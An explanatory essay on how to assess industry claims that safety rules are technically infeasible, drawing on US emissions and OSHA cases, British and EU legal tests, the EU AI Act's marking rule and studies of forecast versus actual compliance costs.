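# Judging industry claims that safety requirements are technically infeasible

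## What firms mean when they call a safeguard infeasible

An infeasibility claim is a statement by a regulated firm that a safeguard is impossible, impossible by the deadline, or too costly. A safeguard here is any device, procedure or software that a rule requires to reduce harm, such as a catalytic converter on a car or a filter for illegal images on a website. Firms make these claims when a government proposes a rule, when they ask for more time to meet one, and when they challenge one in court. Some of the claims have proved false, but others were true, and a few rules demanded things that nobody could do.

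The US Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 ordered carmakers to cut two exhaust pollutants by 90 percent in their 1975 models. Ernest Starkman, a vice president of General Motors (GM), warned that if the company had to fit catalytic converters to all its cars, it was "conceivable that complete stoppage of the entire production could occur". The Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings, attributes the remark to testimony in 1972, and government records show carmakers making the same argument in March 1973. The government later put off the full standard, and by early 1975 GM had converters in 85 percent of its cars, according to a *Science* article by Constance Holden that Muskie placed in the Congressional Record (Muskie 1975, *Clean Air Act*).

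The warning was harder to judge at the time than Cooke (2017) suggests in *Automakers’ Long List of Fights Against Progress*, which was written for an advocacy group and treats the warning as plainly wrong. Starkman had said only that a stoppage was conceivable, and only if the requirement covered every model at once, which in the end it did not. The evidence was also poor. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first ruled on the carmakers' request for a one-year delay, in May 1972, it had results from about 500 test cars. According to the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the appeals court ruling in the dispute, only one of those cars had met the limits, and none had run for the 50,000 miles over which the law required a car to stay within them. Carmakers had tested 384 of the cars, and suppliers of emission controls the other 116. Many of the reports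 didn't say which fuel was used, or failed to explain adjustments to the engine. Even perfect test data would not have settled Starkman's point, because a hand-built prototype that passes is weak evidence that factories can build ten million cars like it.

### Performance standards, technology forcing and lead time

The 1970 law contained a performance standard, which requires a result and lets the firm choose the method. For 1975 cars, the limits were 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. A design standard instead prescribes the method. The Mercatus Center gives the example of a rule requiring cars to have a specific type of catalytic converter.

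To show that a design standard is infeasible, a firm need only show that the prescribed device does not work, but for a performance standard it has to show that every method fails, including those it has not tried and does not want to use. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, found in April 1973 that rotary, stratified-charge and light diesel engines could all meet the 1975 limits. But his ruling, which the Senate Committee on Public Works (1973) printed in *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency*, accepted that the industry could not switch its factories to those engines in time.

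To write a design standard, regulators need reliable information on the costs and options open to each firm, the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) notes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that such knowledge is scattered through an industry and quickly goes out of date. Performance standards ease that problem, but they can be too vague to test. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives the example of a rule requiring developers of the most advanced AI systems to ensure that risks "are reduced to an acceptable level". Nobody can judge whether that is feasible until someone specifies what level is acceptable.

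A technology-forcing rule requires more than existing products can do, so firms must develop something new. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) defines the strategy in nearly those terms and counts the 1970 law and a 1969 airbag mandate as examples. Because a legislature designs such a rule to exceed what existing products can do, "no existing product can do this" is not an objection to it. An objection has to be about what firms could develop, and by when.

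That makes lead time, the time between a rule's adoption and the date by which products must comply, important. The Clean Air Act amendments became law on 31 December 1970 and the 1975 models were due on sale in late summer 1974, so the carmakers had a little over three and a half years. They needed about two of those years to prepare tools and factories. GM in particular argued that the EPA could therefore count only technology that already existed when the firms applied for a delay in 1972. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because the manufacturers' engineers had admitted that they could keep improving a design during those two years.

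### Seven different claims

"Infeasible" can stand for at least seven claims, and evidence that destroys one of them may leave the next untouched.

The most absolute claim of infeasibility is that a requirement contradicts logic or physics. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a mathematical example. For a given AI model and margin of error, an explanation must have at least a certain complexity to match the model's behaviour to within that margin. If a rule requires a simpler explanation at the same margin, no firm can meet it, however much money or time it has. To refute a claim of this type, a critic has to find a mistake in the proof or show that its assumptions do not fit what the rule requires.

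A firm may mean only that nobody has invented the safeguard yet. This is a much weaker claim than saying the safeguard is impossible, though the two can sound alike in a press release. Industries that used chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer, said they would need eight or nine years to find and introduce substitutes. Cheaper alternatives emerged in less than two, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Government Regulation*. A working product, prototype or test from anyone, including a supplier or competitor, refutes this kind of claim if it shows that firms can meet all or part of the requirement.

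When a firm says it can't meet a deadline, the relevant evidence is commercial, such as tooling orders, supply contracts, pilot production lines, or a rival that is on schedule. A prototype doesn't show that the firm can start production in time. Starkman raised a deadline objection in March 1972, at a Senate Committee on Public Works hearing published as *Implementation of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970* (1972). He said that about 22 months remained before final certification testing of the 1975 models, and that GM's suppliers wanted at least two years before the start of production.

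Sometimes "infeasible" means that only certain firms or products can comply. The EPA estimated in 1973 that GM could meet the 1975 limits with at least 93 percent of its sales, Ford with 55 percent and Chrysler with none. Hauling heavy loads took more engine power and made the exhaust hotter in International Harvester's light trucks, and the EPA did not dispute that they would fail. Test results for each firm and model can refute such a claim, as can proof that a firm that cannot comply could buy a system from one that can. If the claim holds up, it is a reason to exempt those firms or products, as the court did for light trucks, but it is weak evidence that others, such as passenger cars, cannot comply.

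Firms also call a safeguard infeasible when they mean that it costs too much. Carmakers first estimated that airbags would cost about $800 a vehicle, but the Pew Charitable Trusts put the real figure closer to $300. Suppliers' price quotations and the bills of firms that have already complied are good evidence of what a safeguard costs, but whether it is "too costly" also depends on what it is worth to the people it protects.

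A firm may concede that a safeguard works but object that it interferes with another aim. In the mid-1970s carmakers argued that tighter exhaust limits would hold back fuel economy. They had some basis for this, since the National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the standards, had warned of fuel penalties of up to 12 percent from systems for controlling nitrogen oxides. But once catalytic converters were cleaning the exhaust, engineers could tune engines for efficiency again, and Holden reported that the fuel savings more than covered the converters' cost. Testing a claimed trade-off requires measuring both aims on the same product at the same setting. If an AI developer says that a classifier (a smaller automated system that sorts requests or outputs into allowed and blocked) would make a model less useful, evaluators need to know the share of both dangerous and harmless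 requests that it blocks. If the competing aim is privacy, they need to know what data the safeguard collects and who can read them.

Finally, a firm may say that nobody can measure or verify compliance. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) collects such complaints about the EU's AI Act, including the lack of agreed benchmarks for concepts such as bias. If separate laboratories can run a published test on the same system and get the same result, the claim is false for whatever the test covers. Firms can also create the difficulty. In 1972, Senator Thomas Eagleton accused the carmakers of trying to make test procedures so complicated that checking every new car would look impossible.

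In practice firms combine these claims. Starkman's statement to the Senate contained at least three: no GM system had met the limits for 50,000 miles, the time was too short, and the last increments of control would cost more than they were worth. He also argued that public health did not require such strict limits, but that claim, right or wrong, has no bearing on feasibility. Ruckelshaus separated the issues in his 1973 decision. He asked whether enough models could pass certification, whether factories could mass-produce them, and whether the converters would last in customers' cars. He largely rejected the industry's fears about durability, but granted the delay because of the risk of trouble in the factories.

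### The same claim under two wordings

An infeasibility claim can be true of one version of a rule and false of another that sounds almost the same. For example, one rule might require an AI developer to block every jailbreak, meaning any way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Another might require the developer to block 99 percent of a specified set, so that a model passes if no more than 10 of 1,000 listed jailbreaks succeed. A developer could meet the second rule and be almost certain to break the first. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. After 500 attempts it is above 99 percent. Under the second rule, however, a developer can tune its safeguards to the list, so an evaluator would want to keep part of the list secret.

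The National Academy of Sciences found in 1972 that the technology to meet the 1975 car standards was "not available at this time". In the same report, it thought it possible that the larger manufacturers would produce cars that qualified if the rules allowed catalyst replacement, low-lead fuel was on sale, and regulators averaged emissions across production cars. None of these conditions required a better engine. For example, if two cars emit 0.30 and 0.50 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, the second fails a limit of 0.41 applied to each car, but both pass if the limit applies to their average of 0.40. Starkman himself told the Senate that averaging might bring new cars within the limits as they left the assembly line.

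Similar gaps appear in debates about AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that many technical methods reduce risk but that none of the existing ones could prove a system safe. A developer could properly have cited that finding against a rule that demanded proof of safety, but not against one that demanded a measured reduction in a named risk. *The Limits of AI Explainability* likewise classes as infeasible any rule that demands "full explainability" without setting an acceptable level of error. A drafter could fix such a rule by adding that level.

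A firm that calls a rule infeasible ought to say which words make it so and what similar version it could meet, so that a regulator has a specific offer to test. Ford did this in the emissions dispute when it proposed interim limits of 1.6 grams of hydrocarbons and 19 grams of carbon monoxide. These were far looser than the statute's limits but about half of what the 1974 rules allowed.

### What the firm knows and what the regulator does not

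Regulators usually have to get their evidence from firms that want a weaker rule. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) observe in *Seeking Truth for Power* that the regulated firm is often the best source on whether a technology is feasible, but has reason to share only what favours it. Performance standards do not remove this problem, because the regulator must often know something about the possible solutions to set a standard at a feasible level.

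Outside experts are less help in checking an industry's claims if they depend on the industry's own data. Eagleton complained that the carmakers relied on the National Academy of Sciences, which had itself relied mainly on the carmakers for its figures. Ruckelshaus found a better check in the witnesses' financial interests. He wrote that he might well have discounted the warnings of production trouble if they had come only from carmakers. But Walker Manufacturing, which made catalyst components, gave the same warnings in the strongest terms, and a second supplier agreed less emphatically. He gave their evidence weight because both companies stood to lose money from a delay.

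The gap is wider in some respects with AI. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven things that developers and deployers tend to have and outsiders lack: the model, the data, internal documentation, usage logs, computing power, expertise, and the software tools for analysis. Anyone can buy a finished car and measure its exhaust, but feasibility disputes often concern products that are not yet for sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in this situation. Regulators may need to know what a company's internal systems can do before they have authority over it, and may need that authority to compel the company to tell them.

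Firms can be too quick to call a safeguard infeasible, but policymakers can also take feasibility for granted. In 1990 California required carmakers to start selling zero-emission vehicles by the end of the decade, and later had to scale the rule back. In its 1972 forecasts, the EPA assumed that emissions from Ford's cars would fall as the cars aged, whereas the Academy expected them to multiply by 2.5. The D.C. Circuit noted that the EPA never explained its assumption. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews the main policy instruments that rely on controls over AI chips and computing power, and finds that they rest on undemonstrated technical assumptions.

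## How the law defines feasible and who must prove it

When nobody has good evidence about whether firms can meet a rule, the outcome depends largely on who bears the burden of proof, because that party must produce the evidence and loses if it is insufficient. Laws differ on who bears this burden, whether one firm's failure counts, and whether cost counts. The five tests below are ordered roughly from least to most favorable to infeasibility claims.

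| Legal test | Who bears the burden of proof | Does one firm's failure count? | Does cost count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Clean Air Act, approval of state plans | The firm, when it seeks relief | Only as a reason to give that firm relief | Not when the EPA approves a plan, but states may consider it |
| US workplace health law, "to the extent feasible" | The agency for the industry, then the firm for itself | Not against the rule, but it can excuse the firm | Only if it threatens the industry |
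| British law, "reasonably practicable" | The firm | Yes, if the reason lies in the site or equipment | Yes, if grossly disproportionate to the benefit |
| EU "best available techniques" | Officials for the general limits, the firm for an exemption | Only for local or technical reasons | Yes |
| EU AI Act, "as far as this is technically feasible" | Unsettled | Unsettled | Yes, with no stated weight |

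### When infeasibility is no objection

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 set limits for cars and also required each state to write a plan for meeting national air quality standards. Missouri's plan limited sulphur dioxide from power stations, and the EPA approved it in May 1972. The Union Electric Company, which supplied St. Louis, obtained one-year waivers, called variances, for its three coal-fired plants. Two of the variances had expired by May 1974, when the EPA notified the company that it was breaking the limits.

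Union Electric asked a federal court to review the EPA's approval of the plan. *The Limits of Judicial Review Under the Clean Air Act* (1975) lists the company's four grounds: the Arab oil embargo, the failure of scrubbers (devices that remove sulphur dioxide from smoke), their rising price, and the difficulty of financing them. The company's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the equipment would cost more than $500 million and still not meet the limits (transcript of *Union Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, 1976).

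The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company in *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), without deciding whether scrubbers worked. Under the statute, the EPA "shall approve" a state plan that meets eight criteria, and feasibility is not among them. Other sections, including the one on cars, expressly required the EPA to consider technology or cost, so the Court treated the omission as deliberate. The history of the law supported that reading. The House had wanted states to meet the health standards "within a reasonable time", but Congress adopted the Senate's three-year deadline. Senator Edmund Muskie, who managed the Senate bill, had warned that industries might have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

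The company could still raise its claim elsewhere. Missouri could have written looser limits for the company into the plan, and could still grant it a waiver, as long as the state's air met the national standards. A firm that failed to persuade state officials might be able to go to a state court. If the national standards were at risk, the state's governor could ask the EPA for a two-year extension when submitting the plan, or later for a one-year postponement. *Impossibility* (1974), a law review comment, lists the conditions for the postponement. The firm must have tried in good faith, the technology must be unavailable, interim measures must reduce the harm, and the plant must be essential to national security or to public health or welfare. The EPA could also consider feasibility when it ordered a violator to comply within a "reasonable" time.

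The Court left open whether a firm could plead infeasibility as a defence if the EPA sued it. At the hearing the government's lawyer, Peter Taft, had accepted that it could. He also conceded that no court would turn off a city's electricity. A judge could instead order the company to burn low-sulphur coal in the worst areas, close one plant, or pay for research, and could review the order every six months. Earlier in the hearing, the company's lawyer had pointed out that it was hard to raise money on Wall Street while waiting to be sued and facing closure or fines of up to $50,000 a day for each plant.

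He had a point, because a firm that truly cannot comply faces uncertainty until someone hears its case. But if the Court had accepted the claim at the approval stage, one company could have overturned a whole state's plan before anyone tried to carry it out. The Court also observed that no plan is literally infeasible, because a polluter can always shut down. Taft's concession showed that this was hardly a realistic threat for a power company.

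### "Capable of being done"

The Occupational Safety and Health Act, also passed in 1970, requires the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), when it limits a toxic substance, to choose the limit that best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible". In 1978 OSHA limited cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis. At least 35,000 current and retired mill workers had the most disabling form of the disease.

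The textile industry argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the costs and benefits of its dust limit. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the majority consulted dictionaries and read "feasible" as "capable of being done". It reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by putting workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable. In the opinion's example, if a cost-benefit analysis favours a limit of 1,000 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air but 500 is feasible, OSHA must choose 500.

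Cost still matters under this test because it can make a limit unachievable for an industry. OSHA forecast a cost of $656.5 million and concluded that some marginal employers might close but the industry would survive. Its figures were rough. Two employees of companies that made dust-control equipment had estimated the largest part, $543 million, assuming looser limits for some operations than OSHA finally set. OSHA replied that their estimate was too high in other respects, for example because it might have included controls for machines that handled only synthetic fibres and gave off no cotton dust.

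OSHA blamed the remaining imprecision on the industry's refusal to share more data. One of the two estimators, Hovan Hocutt, had told the agency's hearing that his sources were confidential: "You can only take my word for the figures." The industry later handed over survey data, but without the number of machines, which OSHA said it needed. The majority accepted the forecast as the best available evidence. Justice Potter Stewart dissented because he thought OSHA had not justified its cost estimate. His objection has some merit, since nobody had shown that the errors would cancel out. But if the majority had agreed with him, an industry could have defeated a rule by withholding its cost data.

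### The typical firm and the whole industry

In *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980), a year before the cotton dust ruling, the D.C. Circuit set out what OSHA must prove. The court was reviewing a rule that cut the limit for lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50, and it applied separate tests for technology and cost.

To show that a limit is technologically feasible, OSHA must show "a reasonable possibility" that the typical firm can meet it in most of its operations. OSHA can cite equipment already in use, or an idea that firms could develop and install before the deadline. It does not have to find a plant that already complies or name the method that firms will use. A limit can count as feasible even if only the most advanced plants have met it, and only in some operations some of the time.

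OSHA must make a reasonable estimate of a rule's cost and show that it is unlikely to threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure. The court accepted that a feasible rule might ruin some marginal firms, and that the law need not keep an employer in business if it had lagged behind its competitors in protecting workers.

Once OSHA has proved both points, the burden shifts to any firm that wants relief. A firm can apply for a temporary waiver, which generally lasts one year and never more than three. It can also wait for OSHA to cite it, then argue that the limit has turned out to be infeasible for a particular operation or for the whole industry. Even if it succeeds, it must reduce the lead as far as it can and give workers respirators to make up the difference. The court accepted predictions in place of proof partly because firms would have these later chances to seek relief.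 It also said OSHA must show that the required controls would substantially reduce exposure even if they missed the limit, so that firms would not spend money for nothing.

OSHA had proved its case for only ten industries, according to a later ruling by the D.C. Circuit (1991), and the court sent 38 others back for further study. OSHA had treated about forty industries as one group, reasoning that they had little lead in the air and needed only simple controls. When it studied them separately, it found the limit feasible for most. But it concluded that small foundries could not afford to meet the limit of 50 micrograms, and it gave those with fewer than 20 employees a limit of 75. In 1991 the court rejected OSHA's finding that makers of brass and bronze ingots could afford to comply.

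Several industries cited their own failures to meet the lead limit as evidence that it was infeasible. OSHA gave these accounts less weight because most of the employers had never surveyed their plants to find the sources of lead. That seems right in general, because a firm's failure is informative about feasibility only if the firm made a serious attempt to comply.

### "Reasonably practicable" and gross disproportion

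British law puts the burden of proof on the firm from the start, but lets it rely more heavily on cost. The leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, arose from a miner's death and concerned the Coal Mines Act 1911, which required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground travelling road. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), an owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach. The owner had to show that the sacrifice needed to avert the risk, in money, time or trouble, was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

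The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still uses this test. In HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance for its own staff, the extreme cases are easy. Spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 is not. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".)

For cases in between, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views held by an association of pipeline operators, gives a formula. A firm may decline a safeguard if

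cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

The factor starts at 1 and varies with the size of the risk, among other things. Suppose an explosion at a plant would kill ten people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. A new safety valve would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000. Over 20 years, the valve would prevent an average of 0.0009 × 10 × 20 = 0.18 deaths. If the firm values preventing a death at £2 million, the valve's benefit is £360,000 over that period.

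If the valve costs £900,000, its cost is 2.5 times its benefit, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the disproportion factor for this risk is 3, the firm has to fit the valve. If the valve costs £1.5 million, the ratio is about 4.2, and the firm may refuse.

Changes in the inputs can reverse that result. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* requires firms to subtract their own savings from the cost. If the £1.5 million valve also saves £600,000 in plant repairs, the net cost falls to £900,000 and the firm must fit it. The firm must also fit it if the explosion is twice as likely as the firm thought and the valve still removes nine-tenths of the risk, because the benefit doubles to £720,000 and the ratio falls to about 2.1. HSE therefore expects firms to test how much their conclusions depend on uncertain inputs, particularly when they use the figures to reject a safeguard.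 HSE has never defined "gross", so the factor itself is also open to argument.

HSE disregards the size and finances of a business when judging whether a safety measure is reasonably practicable, according to a presentation by Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD, 2019). But it accepts that bringing an old plant up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable.

British inspectors also rely less on the best-performing employers than OSHA can. If a few employers adopt a very strict safeguard, inspectors should not demand it of everyone until HSE has recognised it as good practice. After that it becomes the normal minimum. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* allows a firm to use another method, but only if the risks are no greater. Where a technology is too new to have established good practice, firms have to compare risk and sacrifice from first principles.

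### Best available techniques

The European Union uses a more collective procedure for large factories, power stations and intensive farms. The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 requires permits that reflect the "best available techniques" for limiting pollution. A technique is "available" if it has been developed at a scale that would let the industry use it under economically and technically viable conditions, given its costs and advantages. It can qualify even if no plant in the country uses it, as long as operators can reasonably obtain it.

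A bureau of the European Commission in Seville draws up a reference document for each industry. It works with a group of experts from national governments, the industry, environmental organisations and the Commission. The group decides what information it needs, and plant operators fill in questionnaires about their techniques, emissions and use of energy and materials. The bureau writes drafts, and the group comments on them and settles the main conclusions at a final meeting. After national governments vote on the conclusions, the Commission adopts them as law. The conclusions usually include the range of emissions that plants achieve with the best available techniques under normal conditions. Existing plants generally have four years to bring their emissions within the range.

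Most of the data therefore come from the industry, as they did in the American disputes. But here the data cover many working plants, so a company that calls a limit impossible may have to explain why a competitor already meets it. The method is much less useful for safeguards that nobody has built, because no plant can supply data on them. Unlike a technology-forcing rule, it also gives firms little reason to develop such safeguards.

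A regulator may grant a plant a looser limit if meeting the usual one would cost disproportionately more than the environmental benefit is worth. The disproportionate cost must result from the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics, not from the owner's weak finances. A 2024 revision of the directive put more of the burden on operators. Regulators must now set the strictest limit within the range that a plant can achieve, and the operator must assess whether it can meet the strictest end.

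### "As far as this is technically feasible"

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide AI systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". When judging feasibility, providers may take into account the limitations of different types of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

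As worded, the feasibility clause applies only to the quality of the marking. A developer could argue that no watermark (a hidden signal in the content) survives heavy editing, but it would still have to mark its output. The Act does make exceptions, such as for systems that only assist with standard editing.

Although the clause refers to what is "technically" feasible, cost is one of the factors, and the Act does not specify how much cost is too much. It has no counterpart to the British requirement of gross disproportion. It also does not settle whether a small developer may plead its own limited skills or must match what the best developers can do, though the reference to the state of the art supports the stricter reading. The Act does not specify who must prove infeasibility under this clause. An authority that wants to fine a provider would have to prove a breach, but the provider is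 likely to hold most of the test results.

The Act's preamble lists possible methods, including watermarks, metadata (information attached to a file), cryptographic proofs of origin, and logs, and allows providers to combine them. The first draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking AI content, published in December 2025, stated that no single technique was sufficient and called for several layers of marking, including metadata and watermarks. Under that approach, a developer could not prove infeasibility by showing that one technique fails, because it would also have to test the combination. The draft also called for marks that withstand common alterations such as cropping and compression. That narrows the meaning of "robust", but a regulator still needs to know how many marks must survive, and after how much alteration.

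### Who decides what "feasible" means

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* ruling, US judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. If Congress passed a new law requiring "feasible" safeguards without defining the word, an agency could no longer count on courts to accept its view of whether cost matters or whose abilities count.

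The older rulings on feasibility are fairly secure. The Court stated in *Loper Bright* that it was not reopening earlier cases that had relied on *Chevron*, and the decisions on cotton dust, lead and Missouri's air all came before *Chevron*. In *Union Electric* the justices mentioned their deference to the EPA, but they also examined the statute and its history themselves. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" or "reasonable" requirements. Courts then check that the agency has stayed within its powers and explained its decision.

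After *Loper Bright*, courts still defer to agencies on facts. Under the workplace safety law, OSHA's findings stand if substantial evidence supports them, even when the same evidence could support a different conclusion. A judge would decide without deferring to OSHA whether "feasible" refers to the typical firm or to every firm. But if OSHA found that a typical foundry could install a certain ventilation system within four years, the judge would ask only whether the agency had substantial evidence and had dealt with the main objections.

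## How forecast costs have compared with actual costs

The Supreme Court accepted OSHA's rough cost forecast for cotton dust when nobody had a better one, and the forecast turned out to be far too high. Economists have compared the costs forecast before several dozen rules took effect with the actual costs measured afterwards. Most of them studied forecasts by government agencies. There is much less evidence on forecasts by industry, and people who complain that forecasts run high do not always distinguish the two.

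### Forecasts by agencies

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, found 25 rules for which an agency had forecast the cost and someone, usually an independent researcher, had estimated it again later. Eighteen of the rules came from the EPA and OSHA, four from California and three from other countries. The researchers generally called a forecast accurate if the actual cost came within 25 percent of it. By that standard, agencies overestimated the total cost of 12 rules, got five about right and underestimated two. For the other six the evidence was too thin to tell. (The paper's abstract gives the number of underestimates as six, but that is the figure for unit costs.)

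The pattern is weaker for unit costs, such as the cost of removing one ton of a pollutant. Agencies overestimated these costs for 12 rules, underestimated them for six and were about right for seven. The 12 overestimates include six of the seven rules from California and abroad. The EPA and OSHA overestimated unit costs as often as they underestimated them.

The agencies' forecasts of total cost still tended to be too high, often because the rules removed less pollution than expected. Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each on equipment, for a total of $20 million. If only 60 plants install it, the total is $12 million, even though the agency was right about the cost per plant. If the other 40 plants ignored the rule, the public has also lost some of the benefit.

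The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, examined OSHA's forecasts in *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995). Harrington and colleagues used six of its cases, and in four of them OSHA had forecast too high a cost. For cotton dust, OSHA expected textile manufacturers to spend $280.3 million a year, and they spent about $82.8 million. For formaldehyde in metal foundries, it forecast $11.4 million a year, and the actual cost was about $6 million. For ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, it expected hospitals to spend $23.7 million a year, and they spent slightly more. OSHA also expected a more flexible rule for the powered platforms used on high-rise buildings to save $1.7 million a year, but it saved $600,000 at most.

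The remaining two cases were vinyl chloride, described below, and lead. OSHA forecast that the 1978 lead rule would require $150 million in capital spending, but by 1994 firms had spent only $20 million. They had mostly relied on hygiene and protective gear instead of the engineering changes OSHA had in mind, and the air in their plants still exceeded the limit. The low spending therefore does not show that the firms that had called the limit infeasible were wrong.

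Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed 28 published studies of 13 EPA rules, again comparing the agency's forecasts with what happened. For 10 of the 13 rules, firms complied differently from how the EPA had predicted. Only three rules had enough evidence to judge total cost. The EPA had probably overestimated the cost of two and was about right on the third, at least in its early years. It had probably overestimated unit costs for four rules and underestimated them for two, at least for some firms, and the evidence on two more was unclear. Fraas and colleagues declined to draw a general conclusion about whether EPA forecasts run high or low.

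In 2005, the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews US federal rules, compared forecast and actual costs for 40 rules and found an even more balanced record. It found 16 forecasts too high, 12 too low and 12 about right, according to *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011), a working paper by an EPA economist. The 2005 review took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues, so these reviews are not independent.

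Some critics of regulation believe that agencies usually underestimate costs. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an article arguing that agencies tend to inflate benefits and "low-ball" costs, but nearly all the article's evidence concerns benefits. For example, OSHA predicted that an electrical safety rule would prevent 97 deaths a year, and later analysts found that deaths fell by considerably less. Such errors matter when a regulator weighs costs against benefits, but they do not show that agencies underestimated costs.

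### Forecasts by industry

In an early study from 1980, which Simpson summarises, consultants working for the EPA compared forecast and actual capital spending under five rules from the 1970s. Industry had overestimated the spending in four cases and the EPA in three, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger.

Hart Hodges's 1997 study of 12 environmental and workplace rules is much less favorable to industry. Every cost forecast was higher than the later figure, and 11 of the 12 were more than double it. Simpson describes these as industry forecasts, but Harrington and colleagues note that Hodges's conclusions rest only partly on industry studies and that some of his later figures were themselves forecasts.

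| Comparison | Whose forecast | Rules | Too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, total cost | Agencies | 25 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Harrington and colleagues, unit cost | Agencies | 25 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Office of Management and Budget, 2005 | Agencies | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Fraas and colleagues, unit cost | EPA | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
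| Hodges, 1997 | Mainly industry | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 1994, California's air agency forecast that the technology needed to meet the state's rule on low-emission cars would add $114 to the cost of a car, while an industry estimate was $788. A 1998 survey put the actual figure at $83. By these figures, the industry estimate was more than nine times the actual cost, and the agency's was less than 1.4 times. However, the agency that wrote the rule also conducted the survey, and part of the gap between the two estimates arose because the agency and industry treated indirect costs differently.

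An even more famous gap between forecast and actual costs shrinks in the same way. Industry warned that cutting sulphur dioxide from power stations under a 1990 law would cost up to $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s permits to emit a ton sold for about $150. Environmentalists and the head of the EPA cited the contrast. One economist calculated that the proper comparison was between a forecast permit price of $250 and an actual price of about $125, a factor of two instead of ten.

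### Vinyl chloride, 1974 and 1975

In January 1974 the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich reported that three workers from its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver. Doctors saw at most 20 to 30 cases of this rare cancer a year. All three workers had been exposed to vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. At the time, industry followed a limit of 500 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air.

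In April OSHA imposed an emergency limit of 50 ppm. Four days later, a laboratory working for the industry's trade association reported that the gas caused the same cancer in mice at 50 ppm. OSHA then proposed to reduce exposure to the lowest level instruments could detect. Its final rule, issued in October, set a limit of 1 ppm averaged over eight hours.

Vinyl chloride manufacturers said that engineering could never bring them into compliance with OSHA's standard. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard*, a collection of industry statements on an advocacy site, includes a warning that "a valuable industry may disappear" if the rule eliminated all exposure. But the forecast that the manufacturers cited in court came from Foster D. Snell, a consulting firm that OSHA itself had hired. The firm's *Appendices to Preliminary Report Economic Impact Studies* (1974) carries an OSHA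 contract number.

Snell had surveyed the companies and made its own assessment of the technology. It concluded that engineering became uncertain or infeasible below an average of 2 to 5 ppm in plants that made the gas, and below 10 to 15 ppm in plants that turned it into PVC. The gas then sold for 7.41 cents a pound. Snell forecast that the price would rise 4 percent, to 7.69 cents, if the target was 2 to 5 ppm, and 72 percent, to 12.71 cents, if exposure had to be undetectable.

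OSHA answered that no manufacturer had reached 1 ppm, but that none had installed all the available controls either, so all forecasts, including those of the unions that thought the limit attainable, were "essentially conjectural". OSHA conceded that the plants would not reach 1 ppm for every job. The rule required employers to use feasible engineering and work practices to get exposure below the limit. If they could not, they had to get it as low as practicable and give workers respirators to make up the difference. A plant could therefore comply even if Snell was right about the engineering.

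The manufacturers sued, and the Second Circuit ruled against them in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975). Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice, wrote for the court that their objections had no merit. He emphasized the deaths of 13 workers and the industry's "continued procrastination" since the first warning signs. ELR's legal commentary *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* said the court dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could meet the limit. The judges had no evidence of a plant that had met it, and the ruling shows only that OSHA could act on a prediction.

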